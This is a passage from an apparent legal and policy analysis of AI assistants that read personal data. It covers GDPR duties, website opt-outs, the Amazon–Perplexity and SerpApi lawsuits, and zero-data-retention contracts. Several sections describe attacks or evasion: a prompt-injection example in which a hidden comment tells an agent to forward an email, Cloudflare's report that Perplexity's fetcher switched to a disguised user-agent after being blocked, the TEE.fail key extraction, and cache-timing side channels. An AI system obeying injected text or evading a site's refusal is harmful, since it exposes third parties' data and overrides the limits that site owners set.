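The best argument for the provider is that it reads the mailbox only as the user's processor. The user's own activity is exempt, and a processor does not need its own exception from the ban, though it still owes duties such as security. Email services have long stored messages about other people's illnesses on roughly this understanding. Deletion supports the argument if the user controls how long the provider keeps the material and the provider uses it for nothing else. The argument fails if the provider trains its models on the answer,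 because it is then pursuing its own purpose.

The DSK gives some legal weight to the fact that a model does not retain what it reads. Organisations that meet the data protection requirements may use documents containing health data for retrieval, because the data do not stay permanently in the model unless someone trains it on them. This reasoning concerns confidentiality, since a database, unlike a model, can restrict who sees a document. The DSK adds in a footnote that the model always processes the data, so organisations still need an Article 9 exception.

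### Telling people that a system has read about them

Under Article 14, a controller that obtains personal data from someone other than the person concerned must tell that person who it is, why it has the data and where the data came from. It must do so within a month, or by the time it discloses the data to someone else if that is sooner. An assistant discloses the doctor's data when it answers the user, so in principle the doctor should be told by then.

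Article 14(5) excuses a provider from notifying each person mentioned on a page if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the provider must then take other suitable measures, such as publishing the information. The case for this exemption is stronger if the provider deletes the data, because finding the doctor's address would mean collecting more personal data than the assistant needed for the answer. Under Article 11, a controller does not have to acquire or keep extra data only to identify someone.

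The duty to publish a notice remains, just as Bunnings had to tell customers about face scans that lasted four milliseconds. But a public notice does little for the relative, who has no reason to read the privacy policy of a service that someone else uses. The Council of Europe thinks meaningful transparency takes more than a formal notice, though the measures it suggests, such as intelligible interfaces, mainly reach users.

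### Rights when nothing remains

Deletion removes most of the practical value of the right of access. The EDPS gives the example of a person who asks an EU institution for the content of their conversations with its chatbot. The institution checks and replies that it has kept nothing beyond its 30-day limit, and the EDPS presents this as an acceptable answer. The doctor would get the same reply despite never having taken part in a conversation.

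An older ruling, *Rijkeboer* (2009), limits how far a controller can arrange this for itself. The city of Rotterdam kept residents' records for years but after one year deleted the information about who had received them. The Court held that the right of access must cover the past, and that deleting information about disclosures long before the records themselves is not a fair balance unless keeping it would be an excessive burden. A provider that holds an index for months but discards all trace of what it told users about the doctor is in a similar position to Rotterdam, while one that fetches a page live and keeps nothing has a much better case.

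A controller may also be unable to tell whose data it holds. If it can show this, the rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply under Article 11 until the person supplies information that lets the controller identify them. The EDPS considers it good practice to tell the person what information would help. The doctor's name would often be enough to search saved chats, although disclosing the chats could infringe the users' privacy.

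Deletion normally fulfils the right to erasure before anyone asks. But other copies may remain in the chat history or an agent's notes after the user has the answer, and the doctor can still ask for those to be deleted.

The right to object is more useful to the doctor because it covers future processing. Article 21 lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the controller must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 11 does not remove this right. Even if a provider keeps nothing, the doctor can ask it to stop using an outdated article in answers about them, much as people can ask Google to remove a link.

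Regulators broadly agree that people's rights extend to the personal data a system reads and writes, even though they disagree about whether the model itself holds any. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, so people can direct access and erasure requests at a system's inputs and outputs but not at the model itself. In December 2024 the EDPB declined to treat all models as anonymous. According to the EDPS's summary, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The DSK lists prompts, outputs, reference documents and vector databases as covered whichever view of the model is right. A provider therefore cannot rely on the Hamburg argument for personal data in an article its system has just fetched.

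### Accuracy

The accuracy duty protects the doctor from a summary that turns "the regulator is investigating" into "the regulator has suspended the doctor". Deleting the article does not meet this duty, because the user remembers the false statement after the system has discarded the correct source. According to the Council of Europe, a statement that a model invents can be personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, and the duty covers such statements as well as stored datasets.

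Retrieval can reduce errors, but a model may still prefer what it learned in training when that conflicts with its sources, so the DSK recommends instructing the system to answer only from those sources. For external sources, the operator must also check that it may lawfully use them and that the data are suitable and correct. The DSK says web searches regularly fail these requirements.

Taken literally, that sentence would make it hard for any German business to use an assistant that searches the web. But the guidance is expressly limited to systems that an organisation runs on its own computers with a vector database, and it does not discuss the search-engine rulings. Those rulings do not require an operator to verify every page. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the Court held that a person who wants a link removed must provide the evidence of manifest inaccuracy that they can reasonably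 be expected to find, and that the operator need not investigate the facts itself. The ruling is a reasonable guide to errors on the page, but the assistant's own mistakes are different, because the provider can compare its answer with the source and the doctor usually cannot.

The EDPS gives an example of how such a correction might work. An employee complains that an institution's chatbot gives false information about their career. The institution finds nothing in its databases and says it cannot correct the error. The employee then sends the full conversation, including the prompts, and the institution adds an instruction that prevents the system from repeating the statement. This works because someone kept the conversation. The doctor, who never sees the answer, would depend on the user to send it.

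### Security and servers abroad

Deletion lightens the security duty but does not protect the data while the system reads them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that looks harmless. If an agent obeyed a comment below the newspaper article telling it to forward the relative's email to an outside address, deleting the email afterwards would not undo the disclosure. The Council of Europe notes that connecting models to tools, memory and outside services gives attackers more ways in. The EDPS tells institutions that use retrieval to test whether their systems leak personal data from the underlying documents.

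The rules on transfers outside the European Economic Area have no minimum duration either. If an EU business sends the email to a model in the United States, it needs a valid transfer mechanism, such as a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contractual clauses. The EDPS says that using cloud-based AI systems can involve transfers. The Council of Europe adds that cloud services may shift work between countries as they run, so a customer may struggle to say where the data was read. A business can avoid the issue by running the model itself. The DSK thinks retrieval makes this easier, because a smaller model may be enough when the facts come from documents.

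### Impact assessments and automated decisions

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to assess the impact of processing that is likely to create a high risk, particularly when it uses new technology. The controller must do this before processing starts, so deleting the data afterwards does not remove the duty, though it may reduce the risks the controller has to record. A company that lets an assistant search thousands of mailboxes should expect to need an assessment, because the assistant will find health data. The Council of Europe stresses that an assessment does not make processing lawful, and that the right conclusion may be to redesign the system or not start.

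The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Telling a user about a complaint is not such a decision, but a hospital's agent would be making one if it read the article and rejected the doctor's job application. The hospital could not avoid the rule just by having an employee sign off on the rejection. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it.

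Quick deletion can make compliance harder here. The rejected doctor may ask for an explanation, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the Court held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A hospital that has discarded everything its agent read may be unable to give that explanation. The EDPS considers the right to human intervention especially important for agents that make decisions without guidance. It also thinks institutions should generally explain the logic of automated steps that only prepare a human decision.

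The table assumes a provider that really does keep nothing after answering.

| Duty | Effect of immediate deletion |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Lightens it, by making legitimate interests easier to establish |
| Ban on sensitive data | Unchanged, though deletion supports a claim to be only the user's processor |
| Notice | Lightens it, because a public notice is usually enough |
| Access | Largely removes it in practice |
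| Erasure | Fulfils it |
| Objection to future use | Unchanged |
| Accuracy | Unchanged, and errors become harder to trace |
| Security | Lightens it, except for attacks during the reading |
| Transfers abroad | Unchanged |
| Impact assessment | Unchanged, with fewer risks to record |
| Automated decisions | Unchanged, and explanations become harder |

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, and an exception added to Article 9 would have covered sensitive data in the same context. Because the proposal mentioned operation as well as development, it is relevant to an assistant that reads personal data only to answer.

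In the Council of the EU, the member states at first resisted Article 88c, and their April 2026 draft explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Latvia had objected in written comments to the Council that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the retreat and recommended adopting both provisions.

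The member states then changed course and revived the provision as Article 88bis in the position they agreed on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the text, the article allows processing to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests and keeps the balancing test. The exception for sensitive data is much narrower and covers only data present incidentally, as a residue in training data. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of its answers and away from third parties.

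*AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, describes the change as "digital expropriation" and says it would make processing in the context of AI automatically lawful. That seems overstated if the balancing test stays. noyb also says that the added safeguards, including the right to object, merely repeat existing duties. According to KIberblick, however, people could object to AI processing whatever its legal basis, whereas today the right mainly covers processing based on legitimate interests or a public task. noyb's argument that the provision would favour AI companies is stronger, because a court may be reluctant to rule against an interest that the legislator has expressly endorsed.

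Article 88bis would probably change little for the doctor, since the provider already has a good argument from legitimate interests. It would not resolve the case of the relative's email. The user asked the assistant to read that email and compare it with the article, so the health data are not incidental, and an exception that requires keeping them out of the answer would defeat the request. The new text could help with sensitive details that a system picks up by accident, but KIberblick describes that exception in terms of training data. An earlier note from the EU Council presidency suggested a limit of "incidental and residual processing" for operation as well as development, so the final scope could matter a great deal for retrieval.

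Other changes would affect the remaining duties. KIberblick reports that companies would have to notify authorities of a data breach only if it is likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. Companies could also refuse unfounded or excessive access requests more easily. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data.

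None of this was law in December 2026. Negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission cannot begin until the Parliament has its own position. KIberblick, citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects that position in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Among the member states, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to KIberblick, while noyb says Germany supported the AI provision. Both may be right, because Germany's main objection to the package concerned trade secrets.

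## Can a website refuse an AI system that visits on a user's behalf?

Someone named in a news article can only ask an AI provider to stop using the article. The newspaper can act more directly by asking automated visitors to stay away from its site or trying to block them, because an assistant must visit the site, or get a copy from a company that did, before it can read the article. American courts have so far treated asking and blocking very differently, and neither works well against an AI system that looks like an ordinary reader.

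### Asking and blocking

A site usually asks automated visitors to stay out through robots.txt, a text file at a standard address. Each group of rules in the file applies to a named visitor and lists which parts of the site that visitor may open. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal specification of the format in 2022.

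AI companies run several crawlers under different names, so a site can admit some and refuse others. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, OpenAI collects training text as GPTBot, builds its search index as OAI-SearchBot and opens pages at a user's request as ChatGPT-User. Anthropic has a matching set of crawlers. A newspaper can therefore refuse training and still let ChatGPT's search link to its stories. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* examined 70 large publishers and found that 39 fully blocked GPTBot but only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot.

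The file records the site owner's preference but does not block visitors. In December 2025 an American court dismissed a claim that ignoring it is illegal circumvention under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting round a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt* reports that the judge thought the file controlled access no more than a sign telling visitors to "keep off the grass".

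A workshop report published on the RFC Editor site, which holds the internet's standards documents, distinguishes a website's stated preferences from active measures such as paywalls and blocking visitors by network address or declared name. Paywalls also turn away human readers, and blocking by name works only if the visitor gives its real name.

### Visits that a user requests

Providers argue that robots.txt governs crawlers, which follow links across the web without anyone asking for a particular page. They say that when a person asks an assistant about an article, the assistant is only a tool the person uses to read it. Perplexity compared Amazon's suit against it to suing Apple because someone had visited Amazon with Apple's Safari browser, according to a summary of Perplexity's brief by the blog Kaizen.

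Companies act on this argument to different degrees. Google and Perplexity generally ignore robots.txt when a user has triggered the visit. No Hacks, which covers how websites deal with AI agents, reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's user-triggered fetchers follow robots.txt. But OpenAI had changed its documentation in December 2025 to say that the rules may not apply when a user starts the visit.

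Publishers reply that such a visit brings them nothing, because the site pays to serve the page but the person who asked sees no advertisement or subscription offer. In March 2026 the Czech internet industry association, working with publishers' groups, extended its standard opt-out from the EU's data mining exception to cover answers that AI systems produce in real time, according to PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers* (2026). That opt-out binds only companies that need the mining exception, so a provider whose copies qualify for the exemption for temporary copies could disregard it.

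The providers' argument, like the comparison of agents with browsers, is good when the user names the page and weaker when software chooses it. Crawler names don't clearly separate the two cases. The specification.website list describes ChatGPT-User as fetching a page when a user asks for its address, but Claude-User and Perplexity-User as fetching whatever page a user's question needs. A newspaper has no reliable way to admit only the visits in which the reader chose the article.

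Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, tested Perplexity in August 2025 after customers complained that it was reading pages they had closed to it. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, told all bots in robots.txt to stay out, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's answers included details of their content. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from other addresses under a generic label that imitated Chrome on a Mac. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

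Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken a user-driven assistant for a crawler and had blamed Perplexity for another company's traffic. Acting on a user's behalf could justify ignoring robots.txt, but it does not justify changing the user-agent label after a site has refused entry, which is what Perplexity did if Cloudflare attributed the traffic correctly.

### The standards work and the shared signal

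An IETF working group has spent nearly two years on a common way to state preferences about AI. *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026), by the European policy group Open Future, calls the lack of a shared vocabulary a structural risk because several opt-out formats now compete. According to the IETF's notes, the working group's last call for agreement failed, and its chairs responded by cutting contentious terms.

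Paul Keller of Open Future and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit the main draft. In the August 2026 version, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define only two categories:

- **Training** means using material to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content.
- **Search** means using material in an application whose primary purpose is to select items and direct users to them. Results must link to the original, and excerpts may only help users judge relevance. Generating summaries does not count as search.

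Retrieval falls into neither the training nor the search category, because reading an article to answer a question changes no model parameters and a summary is not search. If the newspaper disallows both training and search, its preference about an assistant that summarises its article is still "unknown", and the draft sets no default for unknown preferences. The draft also lets each recipient decide whether to follow a preference.

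A narrower measure came sooner, when Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that they would honour a single robots.txt signal against training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted it to the IETF as a draft that day. A site uses the signal by addressing an ordinary group of rules to `__usage_ai-training` instead of a crawler. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft starts on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow early in the year. OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a general rule against all bots doesn't count as a training preference, so existing files don't opt a site out of training under the new scheme.

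The signal is about training, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes it that way. Cornelißen's conclusion that it does not help against grounding, Google's word for retrieval, is right about the draft but not about Google, which will treat the signal as if the site had blocked Google-Extended. Sites can use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to refuse both training and grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. A newspaper that uses the signal because it objects only to training will therefore also disappear from Gemini's sourced answers, unless it sets a separate rule for Google-Extended, which takes precedence.

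Google-Extended does not apply to AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results, or AI Mode, its conversational search. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that AI is "built into Search", so sites control how these features use their content through their rules for Googlebot, Google's search crawler. In June 2026 Google began testing a separate setting that removes a site from these features without affecting its ordinary ranking, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

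| Control | Refuses training? | Refuses use in answers? |
|---|---|---|
| IETF draft vocabulary | Yes | No category for it |
| Shared robots.txt signal | Yes | Only in Google's Gemini apps and Vertex AI |
| Google-Extended | Yes, for Gemini models | Gemini apps and Vertex AI, but not AI Overviews or AI Mode |
| Google's search setting | No | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Microsoft's new Bing controls | Yes | Yes, as a separate choice |
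| Cloudflare's content signals | Yes | Yes, as a separate choice called AI input |

Microsoft and Cloudflare show that it is technically easy to give sites a separate choice about retrieval. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, reports that sites can refuse AI training, search grounding or both and stay eligible for Bing's results. Cloudflare's signals are preferences that anyone can ignore, although the company reminds data collectors in its policy text that the signals may have legal effect in some countries.

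The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears not to cover a page that an assistant opens to answer one question, unless the provider also trains on it. The code, from July 2025, is voluntary, and model developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. ScrapingBee counted 23 signatories a year later, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, to respect other machine-readable refusals and not to circumvent technical barriers. These promises apply to crawling for data mining and model training, and the chapter's safeguard on outputs applies to answers that reproduce training content.

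### Amazon and the shopping agent

If an AI system ignores a site's request to stay out, the site can sue over the visit itself. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shops in users' password-protected Amazon accounts when they tell it to. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

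Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. In March 2026 the trial court barred the Assistant from the store, holding that Amazon's refusal mattered even though the account holders had agreed.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool. They distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*,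 an older case in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook's platform without passing through a user's machine.

They also applied the rule that courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They feared that, under Amazon's theory, ordinary customers could commit a crime by using an agent.

The court limited its ruling to these two statutes and to this way of connecting. The result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose provider's servers contact the site directly. Most assistants that fetch a news page work in the latter way, so the ruling protects them much less than it protects Comet. It also gives developers a reason to choose the design that websites find hardest to detect.

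The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), published on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman doubts that this is a good outcome, because people could face legal claims for breaking conditions they never read. He also asks why the law should not support Amazon's clear refusal. Website operators need to be able to turn away hostile software, but they tend to claim more control than they need.

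On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity's Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the trial court, and the Assistant may keep shopping in the meantime.

### Getting past Google's barrier

Two other suits concern SerpApi, which runs automated Google searches and sells the results. Google protects its results pages with SearchGuard, which sends each unfamiliar visitor a small program to run. Ordinary browsers run it without the user noticing, but automated systems usually fail and get no results. Google accused SerpApi of breaking section 1201 by bypassing SearchGuard and by selling a service that does so.

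Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit in July 2026. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, she ruled that section 1201 cannot apply to results pages that contain no copyrighted material, and Google may not refile that part of its claim. Some pages carry a panel with pictures or text that Google licenses from others. For those pages, she found Google had not shown that it installed SearchGuard with the copyright owners' authority, as the statute requires. She gave Google 21 days to file a new complaint showing that authority, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed*.

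Reddit, the discussion forum, had a stronger case. It licenses its content to Google, and alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi to add extracts of Reddit posts from Google's results to its retrieval database. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York refused to dismiss most of the section 1201 claims. The judge found that Reddit had plausibly authorised Google to protect its content, because its complaint set out specific terms of their agreement. It did not matter that any human could read the same posts, and the judge compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors.

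The claim against Perplexity also survived, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries. The court dismissed a claim about tools for copying, because SearchGuard controls who gets in, not what they do afterwards. It also dismissed claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. The court assumed for these rulings that Reddit's allegations were true, and the suit continues.

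Techdirt, a technology policy site, objects that Congress wrote section 1201 to stop people from breaking the copy protection on films and software, and that barriers meant to make AI companies pay also shut out everyone else. The warning is fair because if a bot check on a public page has the force of law, it also binds researchers and archivists. But a site that cannot enforce a refusal can only use robots.txt, which has no force under section 1201 after the December 2025 ruling.

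Section 1201, like Szpunar's access test, applies however briefly a provider holds the article, because getting past the barrier is itself the violation. Reddit's case also involves the people whose words the provider reads, because the judge counted as a plausible injury that scraping defeats Reddit's delete function. That function lets people write candidly about subjects such as addiction or fertility and then withdraw what they wrote.

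### Can publishers bargain?

A publisher can make money from its power to refuse only if it can afford to use that power. Szpunar thinks publishers can, because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. In his view, publishers who can block scraping, and sue over answers that copy too closely, are therefore in "a strong bargaining position".

Schrepel, a competition scholar, disputes this premise by citing Szpunar's own observation that blocking Google's bots may affect how a site appears in search. Schrepel argues that if the talks fail, the publisher risks losing the search engine that sends it most of its readers, while the chatbot's provider can turn to another publisher. Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source.

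The French, German, Spanish and UK authorities and the European Commission have all examined dealings between Google and publishers since 2020, and their work supports Schrepel more than Szpunar. Szpunar cites none of them, and Schrepel says none found that publishers can bargain. The French authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024, partly because Google had given publishers no way to refuse its chatbot without affecting how their articles appeared in its other services. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into the conduct at issue in *Like Company*.

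Schrepel's argument is weaker for the chatbot in that case than for Google's search features. Since September 2023, a site has been able to use Google-Extended to refuse the chatbot and stay in search (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). That option became available three months into the period that Like Company complains about. Schrepel's argument applied fully to AI Overviews and AI Mode until Google offered its new setting.

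Regulation seems to have prompted that setting. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed a binding requirement on Google, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, reports that Google must let publishers withhold content from AI search features and from training without a ranking penalty, and must offer controls for single pages by March 2027. Google's new reports include how often AI features showed a publisher's pages but not how often anyone clicked, though the authority's notes call for that figure. Without it, publishers have to guess how much traffic they would lose by refusing.

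The setting removes the threat to a site's search ranking but doesn't address the other half of Schrepel's argument, that a provider can replace most publishers. Reddit sells licences because nobody else has its posts. The local newspaper that broke the story about the doctor is briefly in a similar position, until another site reports the same facts, which copyright allows.

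## Can anyone verify that data were not kept?

A newspaper can see in its server records that an AI company's software opened an article, but neither the newspaper nor a doctor described in the article can see whether the company later deleted the text. For now, most people can only take the provider's word for it. Several rules that favour brief handling, such as the American exception for children's voice recordings and the EU exemption for temporary copies, depend on the data actually being deleted.

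### What a zero data retention contract promises

Only business customers can get zero data retention. Under the standard version, Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest", meaning on a disk or in other lasting storage, so data can still stay in working memory.

Anthropic's prompt cache can stay in memory for up to an hour after its last use and qualifies for zero data retention. Its message threads feature holds the conversation itself in memory, encrypted, for the same period. That feature does not qualify, even though Anthropic never writes the conversation to durable storage. Since the periods are the same, the cache seems to qualify because Anthropic does not count numbers computed from a text as the text. OpenAI makes a similar distinction, and its zero-retention customers may have encrypted key-value numbers on the storage of its machines for up to 24 hours.

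Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's protection covers what other companies do with the data. If a business's assistant sends the relative's email to an outside translation tool, that tool's terms determine how long the email is kept. Customers can also lose the protection by accident. Anthropic warns them not to rely on its software to block features that store data, although it does reject most requests to use them under its arrangement for health records. OpenAI's excluded features may also store content while zero data retention is on. A business could therefore have a valid contract and still leave client files on the provider's servers.

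Most of the other exceptions are for safety monitoring. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years despite the contract, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It may also withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

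Anthropic has a serious reason for requiring 30-day retention with its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a different approach (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that run across related conversations while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a problem, but its staff do not see the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which the alerts go to the customer.

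Both designs accept Anthropic's point that detection requires storage, but they change who stores the data, so "zero" describes only what the AI company holds. This benefits a bank because its records stay under its own keys, but it may not benefit the relative. If an employee's assistant summarises the relative's email at work, a copy of the conversation stays for a time in the employer's cloud account, whereas nobody would have stored it under the older arrangement.

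### When a court orders a company to keep everything

A provider that intends to delete data may lose the right to do so. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations joined. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which might show the chatbot reproducing their articles. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep all of the logs. She asked instead whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

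On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later she denied OpenAI's request to reconsider. She told a hearing that month that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they use ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

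OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out who was affected:

| Covered by the order | Outside it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu |
| Business interface without zero data retention | Business interface with zero data retention |

Wang clarified that the order did not cover Enterprise, whose administrators control how long chats are kept. Zero-retention customers were outside the order for a different reason, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

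The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the company's duty to save new data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue saving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains that the publishers had listed. A Californian who deleted a chat in June 2025 could not count on it being gone within 30 days. OpenAI wrote in October that it still held such data and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

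The publishers also won an order giving them access to logs that OpenAI had kept routinely. It covered 20 million conversations, sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024. The order again excluded business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

Courts may be able to reach data that a company never writes down. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a site accused of helping people find pirated films, to start saving visitor data that had existed only in its servers' working memory. She stressed that other litigants would not always have to do this. But her ruling means that a court could order a company with a zero-retention design to start saving data, even though data the company has already discarded would be much harder to reach.

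The dispute also shows that copyright holders and users can want opposite things, since the publishers needed the logs to prove copying and users wanted them deleted. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). A legal rule that rewards immediate deletion would also reward a company for having no records to give a court.

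### Checking a server from a phone

A contract can be broken or overridden, so some companies have tried to build systems that a user's device can check for itself. The method combines confidential computing, which shields data from the operator of the machine that processes them, with remote attestation, which proves to a distant device what software the machine is running. It works roughly as follows:

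1. The server's processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory. The operator's administrators and other software cannot read what is inside.
2. As the protected area starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
3. The protected area creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware then signs a statement containing the hash and the public key, using a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
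4. The user's device verifies the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software versions.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request with the public key, so that only the protected area can open it. If the operator had installed different software, the hash would not match and the device would send nothing.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It runs on servers built with Apple's own chips, and its protections cover the whole server. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, and designed the servers to discard each request after answering it. Apple publishes every software version in a log that it can add to but not rewrite, and an iPhone will not send data to a server whose software is missing from the log. Outside researchers can download the software and run it on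 a Mac.

The public log matters as much as the hardware. Apple could approve a special version of the software for one targeted user and the signature would still be valid, but the log would force Apple to publish that version where researchers could find it.

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, applies attestation and encryption to Gemini models running on Google's own AI chips. Google said not even its own staff could read the data. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed the system for Google, found some weaknesses, including a timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses. It concluded that the design strongly limited exposure unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise.

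That reservation is hard to remove, because attestation identifies the software a server runs without showing that the software behaves well. Someone still has to read the code to find any flaw that writes requests to disk. No one receives proof that a particular request was deleted, either. Before the device sends a request, it can verify that the server runs a program designed not to keep data, but the user must infer that the data were deleted.

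The scheme also relies on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such a key from an Intel machine using cheap equipment attached to the server's memory. Anyone with the key could falsely certify that the server was running particular software. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the operator of a data centre has.

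For the doctor and the relative, the more basic problem is that attestation gives assurance only to the person whose device performs the check. The user's phone can verify the server before it sends the relative's email, but the relative has no part in that exchange. The protection also does not cover data that leave the server. A search for news about the doctor still reaches a search engine and a newspaper's website, and the answer may stay on the user's phone for years.

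### What response times reveal

Researchers can test some claims without the provider's help. A model answers sooner when it can reuse a prompt cache, so customers who share a cache can test guesses about each other's requests by timing the responses.

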